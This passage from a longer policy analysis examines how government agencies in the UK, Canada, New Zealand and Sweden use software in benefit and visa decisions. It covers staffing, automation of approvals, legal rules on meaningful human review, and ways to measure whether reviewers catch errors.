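The UK's Carer's Allowance provides better evidence about a shortage of staff. The DWP pays this benefit, £83.30 a week in 2025-26, to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. Carers who earn more than that year's weekly limit of £196, after tax and certain expenses, lose the whole payment for that week. A carer who earned £1 too much every week for a year would owe £4,331.60.

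The DWP can see from HMRC's wage data when a carer may have earned too much, but someone still has to check whether the carer has expenses that bring the figure back under the limit. Between 2016 and 2018, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance* (2019), one matching system found an average of 3,220 cases a month worth investigating. The DWP asked its eight staff on this work to investigate only 380 of them. Its internal auditors found that about two-thirds of carers with earnings-related debts above £2,500 would have stopped building up debt sooner if the department had had enough staff.

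A new system, the Verify Earnings and Pensions Service, began sending daily alerts in September 2018. The National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) reports that the DWP received about 1.9 million alerts in 2022-23. Software selected 386,000 of them and grouped these into 107,500 cases. Staff investigated 50,000 of the cases and detected or prevented an overpayment in 12,600. The system deleted any case that nobody had investigated within 187 days.

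Some cases stayed in the queue for much longer. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) explains that each new alert about the same carer restarted the 187-day period, while an algorithm reordered the queue three times a day. A case could therefore stay in the queue without reaching the top or expiring, and one did for more than five years. Caseworkers could not search the queue for urgent cases or deal with similar ones together, and they had to finish the case the algorithm gave them before they could get another.

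In most of the systems described so far, a flag puts the person it concerns at risk. Here, a correct flag would have helped the carer if someone had acted on it quickly. A carer who hears about a problem after two weeks owes only two weeks' benefit. When caseworkers finally opened a case, they checked earnings as far back as 2019, so the carer could owe thousands of pounds.

The Guardian's *'Something has gone very wrong'* (2025) describes Vivienne Groom, who cared for her mother and earned slightly more than the limit by working 16 hours a week in a shop. The newspaper estimates that the DWP received between 15 and 50 alerts about her over five years. If someone had phoned her early on, she might have owed about £1,500. Instead, she had to repay £17,000, and a court convicted her of benefit fraud.

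Her case is extreme. In 2023-24 only 6% of newly identified overpayments, from all causes, exceeded £3,000, down from 13% four years earlier, and the average fell from £1,471 to £988. That suggests the DWP was catching overpayments sooner, even though it did not act on half the cases. But the number of people in debt kept rising, from about 80,000 in 2018-19 to 137,000 in 2023-24, and they owed £252 million in total.

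### A target that half the alerts could meet

According to the National Audit Office, a 2024 review by the Government Internal Audit Agency found that the DWP had set staffing to meet a target for savings on benefits, and needed to investigate only about half of the alerts to do so. In 2023-24 the target was £23 million, and the DWP estimated that it saved £36.5 million.

Peter Schofield, the department's top civil servant, gave MPs a simpler explanation at a UK Parliament committee hearing: "we were only funded for 50%, and we were doing 50%". That is accurate but incomplete. Sayce found that the DWP's own business case had asked for enough staff to process half of the alerts, and the Treasury approved it.

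Investigating the 57,400 cases that the DWP left alone would probably have been cheap. In 2022-23 it spent £2.17 million on 50,000 investigations, or about £43 each. At that price, the remaining cases would have cost another £2.5 million. The DWP estimated that it saved nearly £16 for every pound it spent on this work in 2023-24. Later results suggest that the remaining cases would have been about as fruitful as those it investigated. When staff processed 76% of alerts in 2024-25, 29% of investigations detected or prevented an overpayment, about the same share as before. Sayce infers that the algorithm had not been good at putting the most useful alerts first.

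This is direct evidence of targets, gathered by auditors with access to the department's records. The National Audit Office also found that the DWP had expected each investigator on an earlier system to handle about 47 cases a month. But these targets covered how many cases staff opened and how much money the work saved overall. They do not show that an investigator had to close a case within a set time or reach a particular conclusion.

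### The whistleblower and the reassessment

Staff had warned senior managers about the unchecked alerts years before these audits. In February 2016 Enrico La Rocca, who had worked on Carer's Allowance for two decades, stopped the DWP's most senior official in a car park in Preston. He then sent a memo with 80 anonymised cases, and wrote that limits on data-matching had let overpayments run for two or three years when staff could have caught them within one.

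According to the Guardian, a manager replied five months later that an action plan was in place. La Rocca wrote to the department's financial controller in March 2017 and was told there would be no further correspondence. In August 2018 he wrote to Schofield, objecting that the DWP was preparing to prosecute carers whose overpayments it had partly caused by leaving them unchecked. A director answered in November that carers were responsible for reporting their earnings and that better technology was coming.

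The new technology did arrive, but it found more cases than the DWP had staff to investigate. Extra funding for staff eventually cleared the backlog. In Parallel Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2025), the minister Stephen Timms says that a 27% increase in resources allowed the DWP to clear its stock of alerts by November 2025. Schofield told MPs that staff now dealt with new alerts within days.

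Even with enough staff to open every alert on the day it arrived, the DWP would still have sent some carers wrong demands, though for smaller amounts. Its investigators would have followed guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings that, from April 2015 to September 2025, did not accurately reflect the law.

The DWP began to reassess these cases on 13 April 2026. According to a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), there are more than 200,000 of them, and about 25,000 carers are expected to have their debts reduced, cancelled or refunded. The government has provided £75 million over three financial years. The DWP's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* states that the exercise covers only the faulty guidance. A carer who did earn too much, and whose debt grew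 because nobody opened the alerts, will get nothing from it.

Meanwhile, the DWP kept issuing new demands. According to the campaigning website Benefits and Work, the department issued 22,500 between the publication of Sayce's review and April 2026, including 1,400 in January that relied on the discredited averaging rules. The Work and Pensions Committee criticised this in a letter to the government. Many carers were still waiting in October, when Timms said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Carer's Allowance*, 2026) that the department already had the information it needed in the vast majority of cases.

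### Did heavier caseloads make the checks worse?

When the Carer's Allowance alerts system was new, the DWP's forecasts implied that each investigator would have about 190 cases a month instead of 47. In a working year of 220 days, that would have cut the time for each case from about three hours to 43 minutes, although not every alert needed a full investigation. If staff had worked at that pace, Carer's Allowance would be a good place to look for rubber-stamping.

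They did not come close. Dividing the National Audit Office's count of investigations by its count of investigators gives the actual load:

| Year | Investigators (full-time equivalent) | Cases investigated | Cases per investigator per month | Share that detected or prevented an overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 51 | 35,100 | 57 | 38% |
| 2020-21 | 35 | 38,000 | 90 | 19% |
| 2021-22 | 71 | 46,100 | 54 | 29% |
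| 2022-23 | 64 | 50,000 | 65 | 25% |
| 2023-24 (nine months of records) | 61 | 35,200 | 64 | 30% |

Even in the busiest year, investigators had about an hour and a half per case on average. The DWP mostly dealt with the staff shortage by leaving cases unopened rather than rushing the ones it opened. This example is strong evidence that an understaffed agency will ignore correct flags, but it provides little evidence about whether overworked staff approve incorrect ones.

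In the table, investigators found the fewest overpayments per case in 2020-21, when each of them handled the most cases. They may have missed some because they were rushed. But that was the first year of the pandemic, when many people's work and earnings changed, so the alerts themselves may have been less useful. Alternatively, if many alerts concerned claims that had already ended, staff could have closed them quickly, which would raise the number of cases per person and lower the share with an overpayment. Between 2019-20 and 2021-22, that share fell by 9 percentage points although the load hardly changed, so something other than workload clearly affects it.

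### A test of workload

To find out whether workload turns review into a formality, an agency would have to vary the caseload while keeping the software, the threshold for a flag and the mix of cases the same. It could give each caseworker 15 flagged cases a day in some weeks and 30 in others, with the weeks chosen at random. Comparing each caseworker's lighter and heavier weeks would keep differences in skill from distorting the result. The DWP's extra staff did not provide such a test because, although the alert system stayed in place, the department did not choose at random who got a lighter load and has not published how often investigators reached the wrong answer.

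The agency would also need to plant some flags it knows are wrong. If caseworkers catch 80% of planted errors in light weeks and 60% in heavy ones, about 80 planted errors in each kind of week would usually be enough to detect the difference. A small office would need more, because errors reviewed by the same person are not independent.

A second comparison could keep the caseload at 30 but require the same written reasons for confirming a flag as for overruling it. If caseworkers then overruled more of the planted errors, the uneven paperwork would have been part of the problem. But writing reasons for every confirmation takes time, so the agency would have to count the cases caseworkers left unopened in each condition as well as the errors in those they finished.

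## Automating approvals and leaving refusals to officers

To give caseworkers more time for difficult files, some agencies let software approve clearly eligible claims without human review. The software can't refuse a claim, so it sends all the others to a person.

The argument for automating only approvals is that a wrongly refused claimant may be unable to pay the rent and have no idea how to appeal, while a wrong approval mainly costs the agency money. Wrong approvals can also hurt claimants, because agencies recover overpayments, and some carers whom the DWP wrongly paid for years ended up owing thousands of pounds. But a wrong refusal usually harms the claimant sooner.

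Automating approvals also saves time, but officers benefit only if they can spend it on the remaining claims. Suppose an office spends 20 minutes on each of 10,000 claims, and software starts approving 7,000 of them. With the same staff, officers have about 67 minutes for each remaining claim. If the agency cuts the staff by 70%, they are back to 20 minutes per claim, even though the remaining claims are the harder ones.

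### The claims left over

Suppose also that 9,000 of the 10,000 claims are eligible, and that the software approves 7,000 of these without making a mistake:

| | All claims | Approved by software | Left for officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 9,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Ineligible | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Share to refuse | 10% | 0% | 33% |

An officer who used to refuse one claim in ten should now refuse one in three, so a higher refusal rate among the remaining claims is not a sign of bias. The missing approval is evidence against a claim, since officers receive all the ineligible claims but only two in nine of the eligible ones. The danger is that officers treat it as a reason to refuse, because they can easily count the same evidence twice. If the software held back a visa application because the applicant had never travelled, an officer who counts both the missing approval and the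 lack of travel against the applicant is counting one fact twice.

A modest amount of suspicion could cancel out the benefit. Suppose officers working without software wrongly refused 1% of the 7,000 simple eligible claims and 5% of the 2,000 harder ones, or 170 people in all. The software refuses nobody and prevents the 70 mistakes on simple claims. But if officers' error rate on the harder claims then rises above 8.5%, they will wrongly refuse more than the original 170 people.

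Experts disagree about how likely this is. In RNZ's *AI use for job seekers* (2025), Simon McCallum of Victoria University of Wellington predicts that staff who deal only with potentially problematic people will start to see them all as problematic. Edmund Lai, a computer scientist at AUT, sees no problem with screening out routine cases if a person properly examines the rest. Neither had measurements from an office that works this way.

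### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used such software on online visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018, and from all other countries since January 2022, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains the steps. The software sends complex applications to an officer for a full review and approves the eligibility of routine ones. Eligibility includes questions such as whether the visitor is likely to leave on time. For these routine applications, an officer then does the security and criminal checks, can overturn the software's approval, and makes the final decision.

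Most of IRCC's other approval tools also approve only eligibility. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two exceptions, electronic travel authorisations and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians, where software gives final approval in some cases.

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the government's impact assessment and peer review of the visitor visa system. IRCC kept the system's decision-tree model because it is easier to explain than the more complex models the reviewers suggested trying. Officers do not see the rules or the software's analysis, so they cannot copy a particular reason from it. But an officer asked to assess eligibility can probably work out that the software did not approve it. IRCC trains officers not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse, which suggests that they can tell when one is missing.

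Data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry reviewed a similar tool for work permits and warned that officers might do the remaining checks less strictly once the software had approved someone's eligibility. IRCC acknowledged this risk in its reply, published in *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, and added the opposite risk, that officers might refuse more of the applications the software had not approved. The department's main safeguard is to have staff fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week.

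That works well for finding wrong approvals, but it does less for people whose cases are not approved automatically. As with the DWP's control group, a few routine cases among an officer's cases hardly change what the officer expects of the rest.

Auditors have measured the effect on waiting times. In *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023), the Auditor General of Canada examined a tool that IRCC introduced in April 2021 for people in Canada whose spouse or partner sponsors them. Applications with an automatic eligibility approval took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5. The tool sent almost all Haitian applicants to manual processing, and they waited twice as long for a final decision.

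Manual cases are often more complex, which may explain part of the gap. But IRCC also had annual admission targets to meet, and it knew that it was finishing the automatically approved applications first and leaving the others waiting. The tool's stated purpose was to shorten everyone's wait by putting some of the time it saved into the manual cases. The department had not checked whether this happened. In its *Responses to the OAG's Report on Permanent Residents* (2024), IRCC promised to monitor both groups but said that equal waiting times were not possible. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the manual cases had not received more staff.

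A long wait can be as bad as a refusal. Das and colleagues quote a pregnant woman on Reddit who wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and would have had no use for a visa in January. The government's assessment nevertheless rated the visa system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only approvals. This reasoning leaves out applicants the software does not approve.

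Those people also have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them, according to a lawyer quoted in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Another lawyer in the article argues that officers look for reasons to refuse files flagged as high-risk, but this is more a suspicion than a finding, because she has seen officers' notes mention risk indicators only a handful of times in thousands of cases.

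### New Zealand moves from renewals to suspensions

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development started with a narrow version of the design. People on Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment benefit, reapply every 26 weeks, and software renews the benefit if they pass simple checks. In April 2025 the ministry told RNZ that only a staff member could decline a renewal.

A law that took effect on 2 March 2026 went further. It requires the ministry to check at least once every 52 weeks whether people on certain benefits still qualify. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the software continues the benefit at the current rate if a client confirms that the ministry's information is correct, and suspends it if the client does not answer in time. Staff deal with anyone who reports a change.

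So many people returned their forms at once that staff could not process them all before the deadline, and some people lost their payments although they had done everything the ministry asked. The software may well have treated an unprocessed form as no response. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some were* (2026) reports that the ministry restored and backdated the payments but could not say how many people were affected. The reviews also disrupted a winter heating payment for 14,862 pensioners and veterans, because nobody had listed that payment as exempt from suspension. By September, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* (2026), a review had found NZ$2.5 million in payment errors.

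In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, a union, blames job cuts. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the ministry admitted that it had fallen behind. An overworked officer in Canada delays an approval, but the same delay in New Zealand could stop a payment that someone was living on. The ministry could prevent this by making the software wait whenever a form has arrived, even if no one has read it.

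Parliament passed another law widening the ministry's powers before these failures became public. It did so under urgency in late May, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), and New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) dates the royal assent to 4 June. The law lets the ministry approve software to make "any decision" under specified provisions. The ministry planned to use this power to suspend medical benefits when people do not respond to a review, and to remove children from a caregiver's benefit when they turn 18, unless the caregiver shows that the child is still studying and not financially independent.

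The ministry's statement on the bill cites no published review or evaluation behind the policy, and records that the Privacy Commissioner's office remained concerned about such a general power. The Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, updated in 2026, requires a person to review any automated decision that a client challenges. The reviewer can correct the decision and look beyond the original question. But this safeguard only helps clients who notice a problem and complain.

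### Trelleborg and Kungsbacka

The Swedish town of Trelleborg is well known for automating social assistance, the benefit of last resort. OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, credits the system with cutting handling time from ten days to one. Slides by Schlyter (2018), who worked for the municipality, appear to show that software did the calculation in 63% to 79% of each month's cases but made the decision and the payment in only 26% to 37%, leaving most decisions to caseworkers.

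It is unclear whether officers made all the refusals in Trelleborg. The slides do not separate approvals from refusals, and the OECD entry says that "all decisions" took less than 24 hours. If any of the third of decisions that were automated were refusals, Trelleborg was not an example of this design. Stockholm University's *Outcomes of robot process automation support in practical work with social assistance* describes a looser arrangement in Swedish municipalities, where software proposes decisions that social workers "may" review, which does not guarantee that anyone examines a refusal.

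Accounts also differ on how the saved time was used. According to the OECD entry, caseworkers would do more work with individual clients, while the Eticas Foundation reports that the number of caseworkers fell from 11 to 3. Both could be true if the other eight moved to helping people find jobs. Trelleborg's spending on social assistance fell by 11% between 2016 and 2017, and the number of people leaving it for work or study rose from 369 to 450. Without a comparison town, nobody can tell how much of this was due to the software, or whether some eligible people went without assistance.

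When Kungsbacka introduced the "Trelleborg model" in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, and most never came back, according to AlgorithmWatch. A union representative said they doubted that the automation was legal and objected to moving responsibility for financial aid from social services to the department of work. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated its decisions by early 2020, so the staff were reacting to the plan and the reorganisation rather than to automatic refusals they had seen. Their departure was still a loss, because a design that leaves the hard cases to caseworkers needs staff who know how to judge them.

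### What counts as an approval

An approval can also leave someone with less money than they are entitled to. If a New Zealander's rent has gone up but she confirms her old details by mistake, the software continues her benefit at the old rate. If the correct rate is $40 a week higher, she will lose $2,080 over a year, and the ministry's records will show a successful automatic approval.

Suspensions and recalculations are even harder to classify. Stopping a payment because a form is missing does not formally reject the claim, but the claimant still goes without the money. A stricter rule would let software act alone only when it leaves the claimant with at least as much as before. That would rule out automatic suspensions, but it would also require an officer to confirm every reduction caused by a rise in wages. An agency like the DWP, which recalculates millions of awards a month, could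 hardly manage that.

Fraud may also move to the automatic route once people learn what a routine claim looks like. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 ineligible claimants in the example learn to make their claims look routine. The software then approves 7,300 claims, about 4% of them wrongly, and the share that officers should refuse drops from 33% to 26%. Managers might conclude that claimants had become more honest. IRCC keeps its rules secret partly to prevent this kind of fraud, but the secrecy also makes it harder for applicants to spot a mistake. New Zealand's standard requires an assessment of the fraud risk before the ministry automates a decision. In the yearly reviews, staff must also look at certain cases in which a client has reported no changes for three years.

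### The missing comparison

None of the three countries has published a test of whether officers become more suspicious of claims that software did not approve. An agency could run one by sending a random tenth of all claims straight to officers. The software would still sort these claims, but nobody would see or act on the result. If officers refused a smaller share of the claims the software would have held back than of similar claims it did hold back, the difference would be due to what they knew or guessed about the sorting.

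In the example, this would give only about 300 such claims to compare, so a gap of 5 percentage points could still be due to chance. Canada sorts hundreds of thousands of visa applications a year and could easily get a large enough sample. Officers who had not seen the first decision would have to reassess some of the refusals to find out which were wrong. The test would also make some people wait for an approval that the software could have given at once.

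New Zealand would have trouble even with the simpler check of counting complaints about automated decisions. When asked for that number, the Ministry of Social Development replied in *Official Information Act request* (2025) that it does not sort complaints by topic and would have to read them all to find out.

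## What laws on human review require, and whether the evidence supports them

The EU and the UK apply their special rules on automated decisions only when no person was meaningfully involved. An agency can avoid those rules by showing that a caseworker was, so whether they apply depends on what counts as meaningful involvement.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. The last exception matters most to public agencies, because a parliament can allow them to automate decisions as long as it also protects the people affected.

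In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. Had the court accepted this argument, the woman would have had no one to question about her score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

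The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that a benefits office follows almost automatically, but it is hard to prove that an office draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. That finding is a kind of agreement rate, which cannot by itself show deference.

The GDPR may change. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating amendments in April.

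### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. People affected by a significant decision of this kind have the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

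The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out five criteria. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

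The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. Neither occasional spot checks nor data entry is enough, so the Dutch clerks who entered student grant forms into a computer that made the decisions would not meet the criteria.

The guidance has a potentially serious gap, because the ICO says a system that simply applies a rule a person has already set, such as shop software that rejects a type of payment card, is not making a decision. An agency might argue that Robodebt's averaging, or the Universal Credit formula that counted two months' wages together, was also just a rule set in advance. That argument might fail, since the ICO lists working out someone's tax as a decision with legal effect. But the final guidance should rule it out, because some of the worst failures in public benefits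 came from simple rules.

That final version has not appeared. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still calls the guidance forthcoming. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

If a caseworker is meaningfully involved, the four new rights do not apply, even if software strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older rule can partly fill this gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the courts overturned a minister's order to a local council because he had not gathered the facts he needed to judge whether the council was acting unreasonably. Huq thinks that an official who relies heavily on software should likewise have to find out whether it is reliable and suited to the task. This would help where staff know almost nothing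 about a score. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have considered its inquiries sufficient, and a claimant would first have to discover that the agency had used software.

### The AI Act and Canada's directive

The EU's AI Act classes many systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

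None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to delay these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include benefits tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also weakened a general training duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

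Being aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment still passed on some of the AI's bias after being warned.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. Departments answer a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, software may decide without a person's direct involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision. The weakness is that departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, as the immigration department did for its visitor visa software.

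### What the rules leave out

The laws and guidance cover some of the four conditions for meaningful review much better than others:

| | Information | Authority | Time | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Understanding of the system's limits and output | Power to override or stop it | "Support", without details | Awareness of automation bias only |
| ICO's draft guidance | Training, and the data behind the decision | Discretion to change the result | Review before the decision takes effect, but no minimum time | Not among the five criteria |
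| Canada's directive | Training | Final decision at the upper two levels | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The ICO used to pay more attention to incentives. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system. An agency could meet all five of the ICO's current criteria and still pressure its staff to agree with the system, as some screeners in Allegheny County felt their agency did.

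The rules on information also have an important gap. They require reviewers to understand the software and the data it used, but they do not require that reviewers have any other evidence, such as the records that let the Allegheny screeners compensate for wrong scores.

### Green's objection

Green's warning that human oversight can make a faulty tool look acceptable comes from a review of 41 policies that call for such oversight. In the version published in 2022, he also argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the tool.

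Trained staff with independent information have corrected errors, as in Allegheny County, so the criticism that human reviewers cannot do the job is too sweeping. But the same screeners were much worse at correcting scores that were too high, and wrong suggestions misled many of the Los Angeles advisers. A law that requires "a human" treats all these reviewers the same. Green's demand for evidence about the particular tool and staff is therefore still justified.

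It is harder to test whether oversight policies legitimise bad tools. Officials often defend a system by mentioning that a human makes the decision, but that does not prove they would have rejected the system otherwise. To establish that, researchers would need records of how agencies decided what to buy.

### Proposals that go further

In the United States, constitutional due process generally entitles people to notice of a benefits decision, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, points out that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm or have no other criteria to apply. The report recommends that agencies first consider whether to use an algorithm at all. It says agencies that do use one should involve benefit recipients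 from the design stage onwards and create dedicated oversight jobs with enough time and support to analyse and overturn decisions.

These proposals cover time and staffing better than the laws do, but the evidence behind them is thin. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that research has not established which methods work in benefits offices or what training reviewers need. They also state that human oversight improves outcomes and limits bias, but the source they cite for this, Green, argues that people mostly cannot provide such oversight.

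In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, including problems such as time pressure and confusing screens. This is a better starting point than asking whether a reviewer exists, but an agency could still document compliance without finding out whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

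### Reading the summary before the file

All these rules are written for software that produces a score or recommendation that a person can accept or reject. A newer kind of tool only summarises the evidence. One example is the Barring Referral AI Summary Tool at the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the UK's lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. The lists contain almost 110,000 names. The UK government requires departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people, and the DBS published its record for this tool in October 2026.

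*An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length from the record of a tool used by the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS). The tool uses language models to summarise the documents in a referral, with citations to the originals. Caseworkers see the summary when they first open a case that arrived through the online portal. About 16 caseworkers use it to decide which of some 1,200 cases a month go further. According to the record, they "still review the evidence and make all decisions as before". The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, 15 redacted training cases and roughly 140 real cases, but has not published an accuracy figure.

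The DBS recognises that staff may rely too much on the summaries. Its safeguards are training, guidance, a duty to read the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these all amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little unfair to the quality checks, because a checker who read the file without the summary could catch a mistake.

Illingworth has a stronger point about omissions. The automatic checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the software retrieved, not whether it retrieved the right ones. If the software misses the one page that describes an assault, a caseworker can click on every citation and find nothing wrong, because every sentence in the summary can still be accurate.

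Such a mistake is also less likely to come to light than a false accusation. Someone the DBS intends to bar receives the evidence and has eight weeks to respond. If the DBS closes a case because the summary left out the assault, the person it concerns has no reason to complain.

The caseworkers seem to have time to read the files. By these figures, each handles about 75 cases a month, which allows roughly two hours per case if they do nothing else. But they see the software's summary first. In Douglas County, where teams saw the score last, Eiermann and colleagues found that it rarely changed a team's mind. If first impressions persist as strongly at the DBS, a caseworker who starts with a reassuring summary may read the file less critically.

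The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has a tool that summarises asylum interviews. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Open Rights Group, caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the original interview. A caseworker who reads only the summary would probably fail the ICO's criterion about considering the relevant data. But a summary that makes no recommendation may not count as a "decision" by the software, so the law could treat the asylum decision as fully human.

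### What an agency could measure

In 2019, the ICO advised looking for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output. An agency can do better by measuring whether reviewers agree for good reasons.

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. The agency mixes wrong recommendations into the normal work. A reviewer's score is the percentage of wrong recommendations they overrule minus the percentage of correct ones they overrule. Someone who overrules 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones scores 55 points, while someone who overrules 3% of cases at random scores about zero. The planted cases should be fictional or already closed, so that no real claimant is harmed if a reviewer misses the error.

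**Judgements recorded before the score appears** reveal what the software adds. Suppose two offices each make a yes-or-no decision in 1,000 cases, and staff initially disagree with the software in 200. A later expert review finds that the software was right in 120 of these and wrong in 80:

| | Switched when the software was right | Switched when it was wrong | Correct final decisions out of 200 |
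|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 90 | 60 | 110 |
| Office B | 90 | 20 | 150 |
| Always following the software | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| Never following it | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Staff in office A make better decisions with the software than without it, but worse ones than if they had always followed its recommendations. They switch to its answer three-quarters of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Only office B's reviewers make better decisions than the software alone.

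An agency can better judge how overrides affect later outcomes if it assigns cases to reviewers at random, because it can then compare outcomes in cases handled by reviewers who often override the algorithm with those handled by reviewers who rarely do. This comparison could show whether frequent overriding helps or harms people, but not whether any particular override was right.

Time per case mainly helps identify reviews too short for the caseworker to have read the file. Someone who closes a 60-page file after two minutes has not read it, but an hour with the file open is much weaker evidence that they have.

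Requiring the same paperwork whether reviewers accept or reject a recommendation removes one reason to accept it. Either way, the same short form could ask for the deciding fact and the document it came from. These forms would also provide the record of human involvement that the ICO wants.

The DBS could adapt several of these measures to its summaries. It could hide the summary in a random share of cases until the caseworker has read the file and made a provisional decision. It could also remove a crucial fact from each summary in a set of closed cases and see which caseworkers find it in the documents. If each of the 16 caseworkers reviewed ten altered cases and they found half of the missing facts overall, the estimate would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points, or somewhat less precise if caseworkers differed a lot in skill. Checking ordinary summaries would be much slower.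 If 2% of them left out something crucial, a random sample of 60 would have a 30% chance of containing no such omission.
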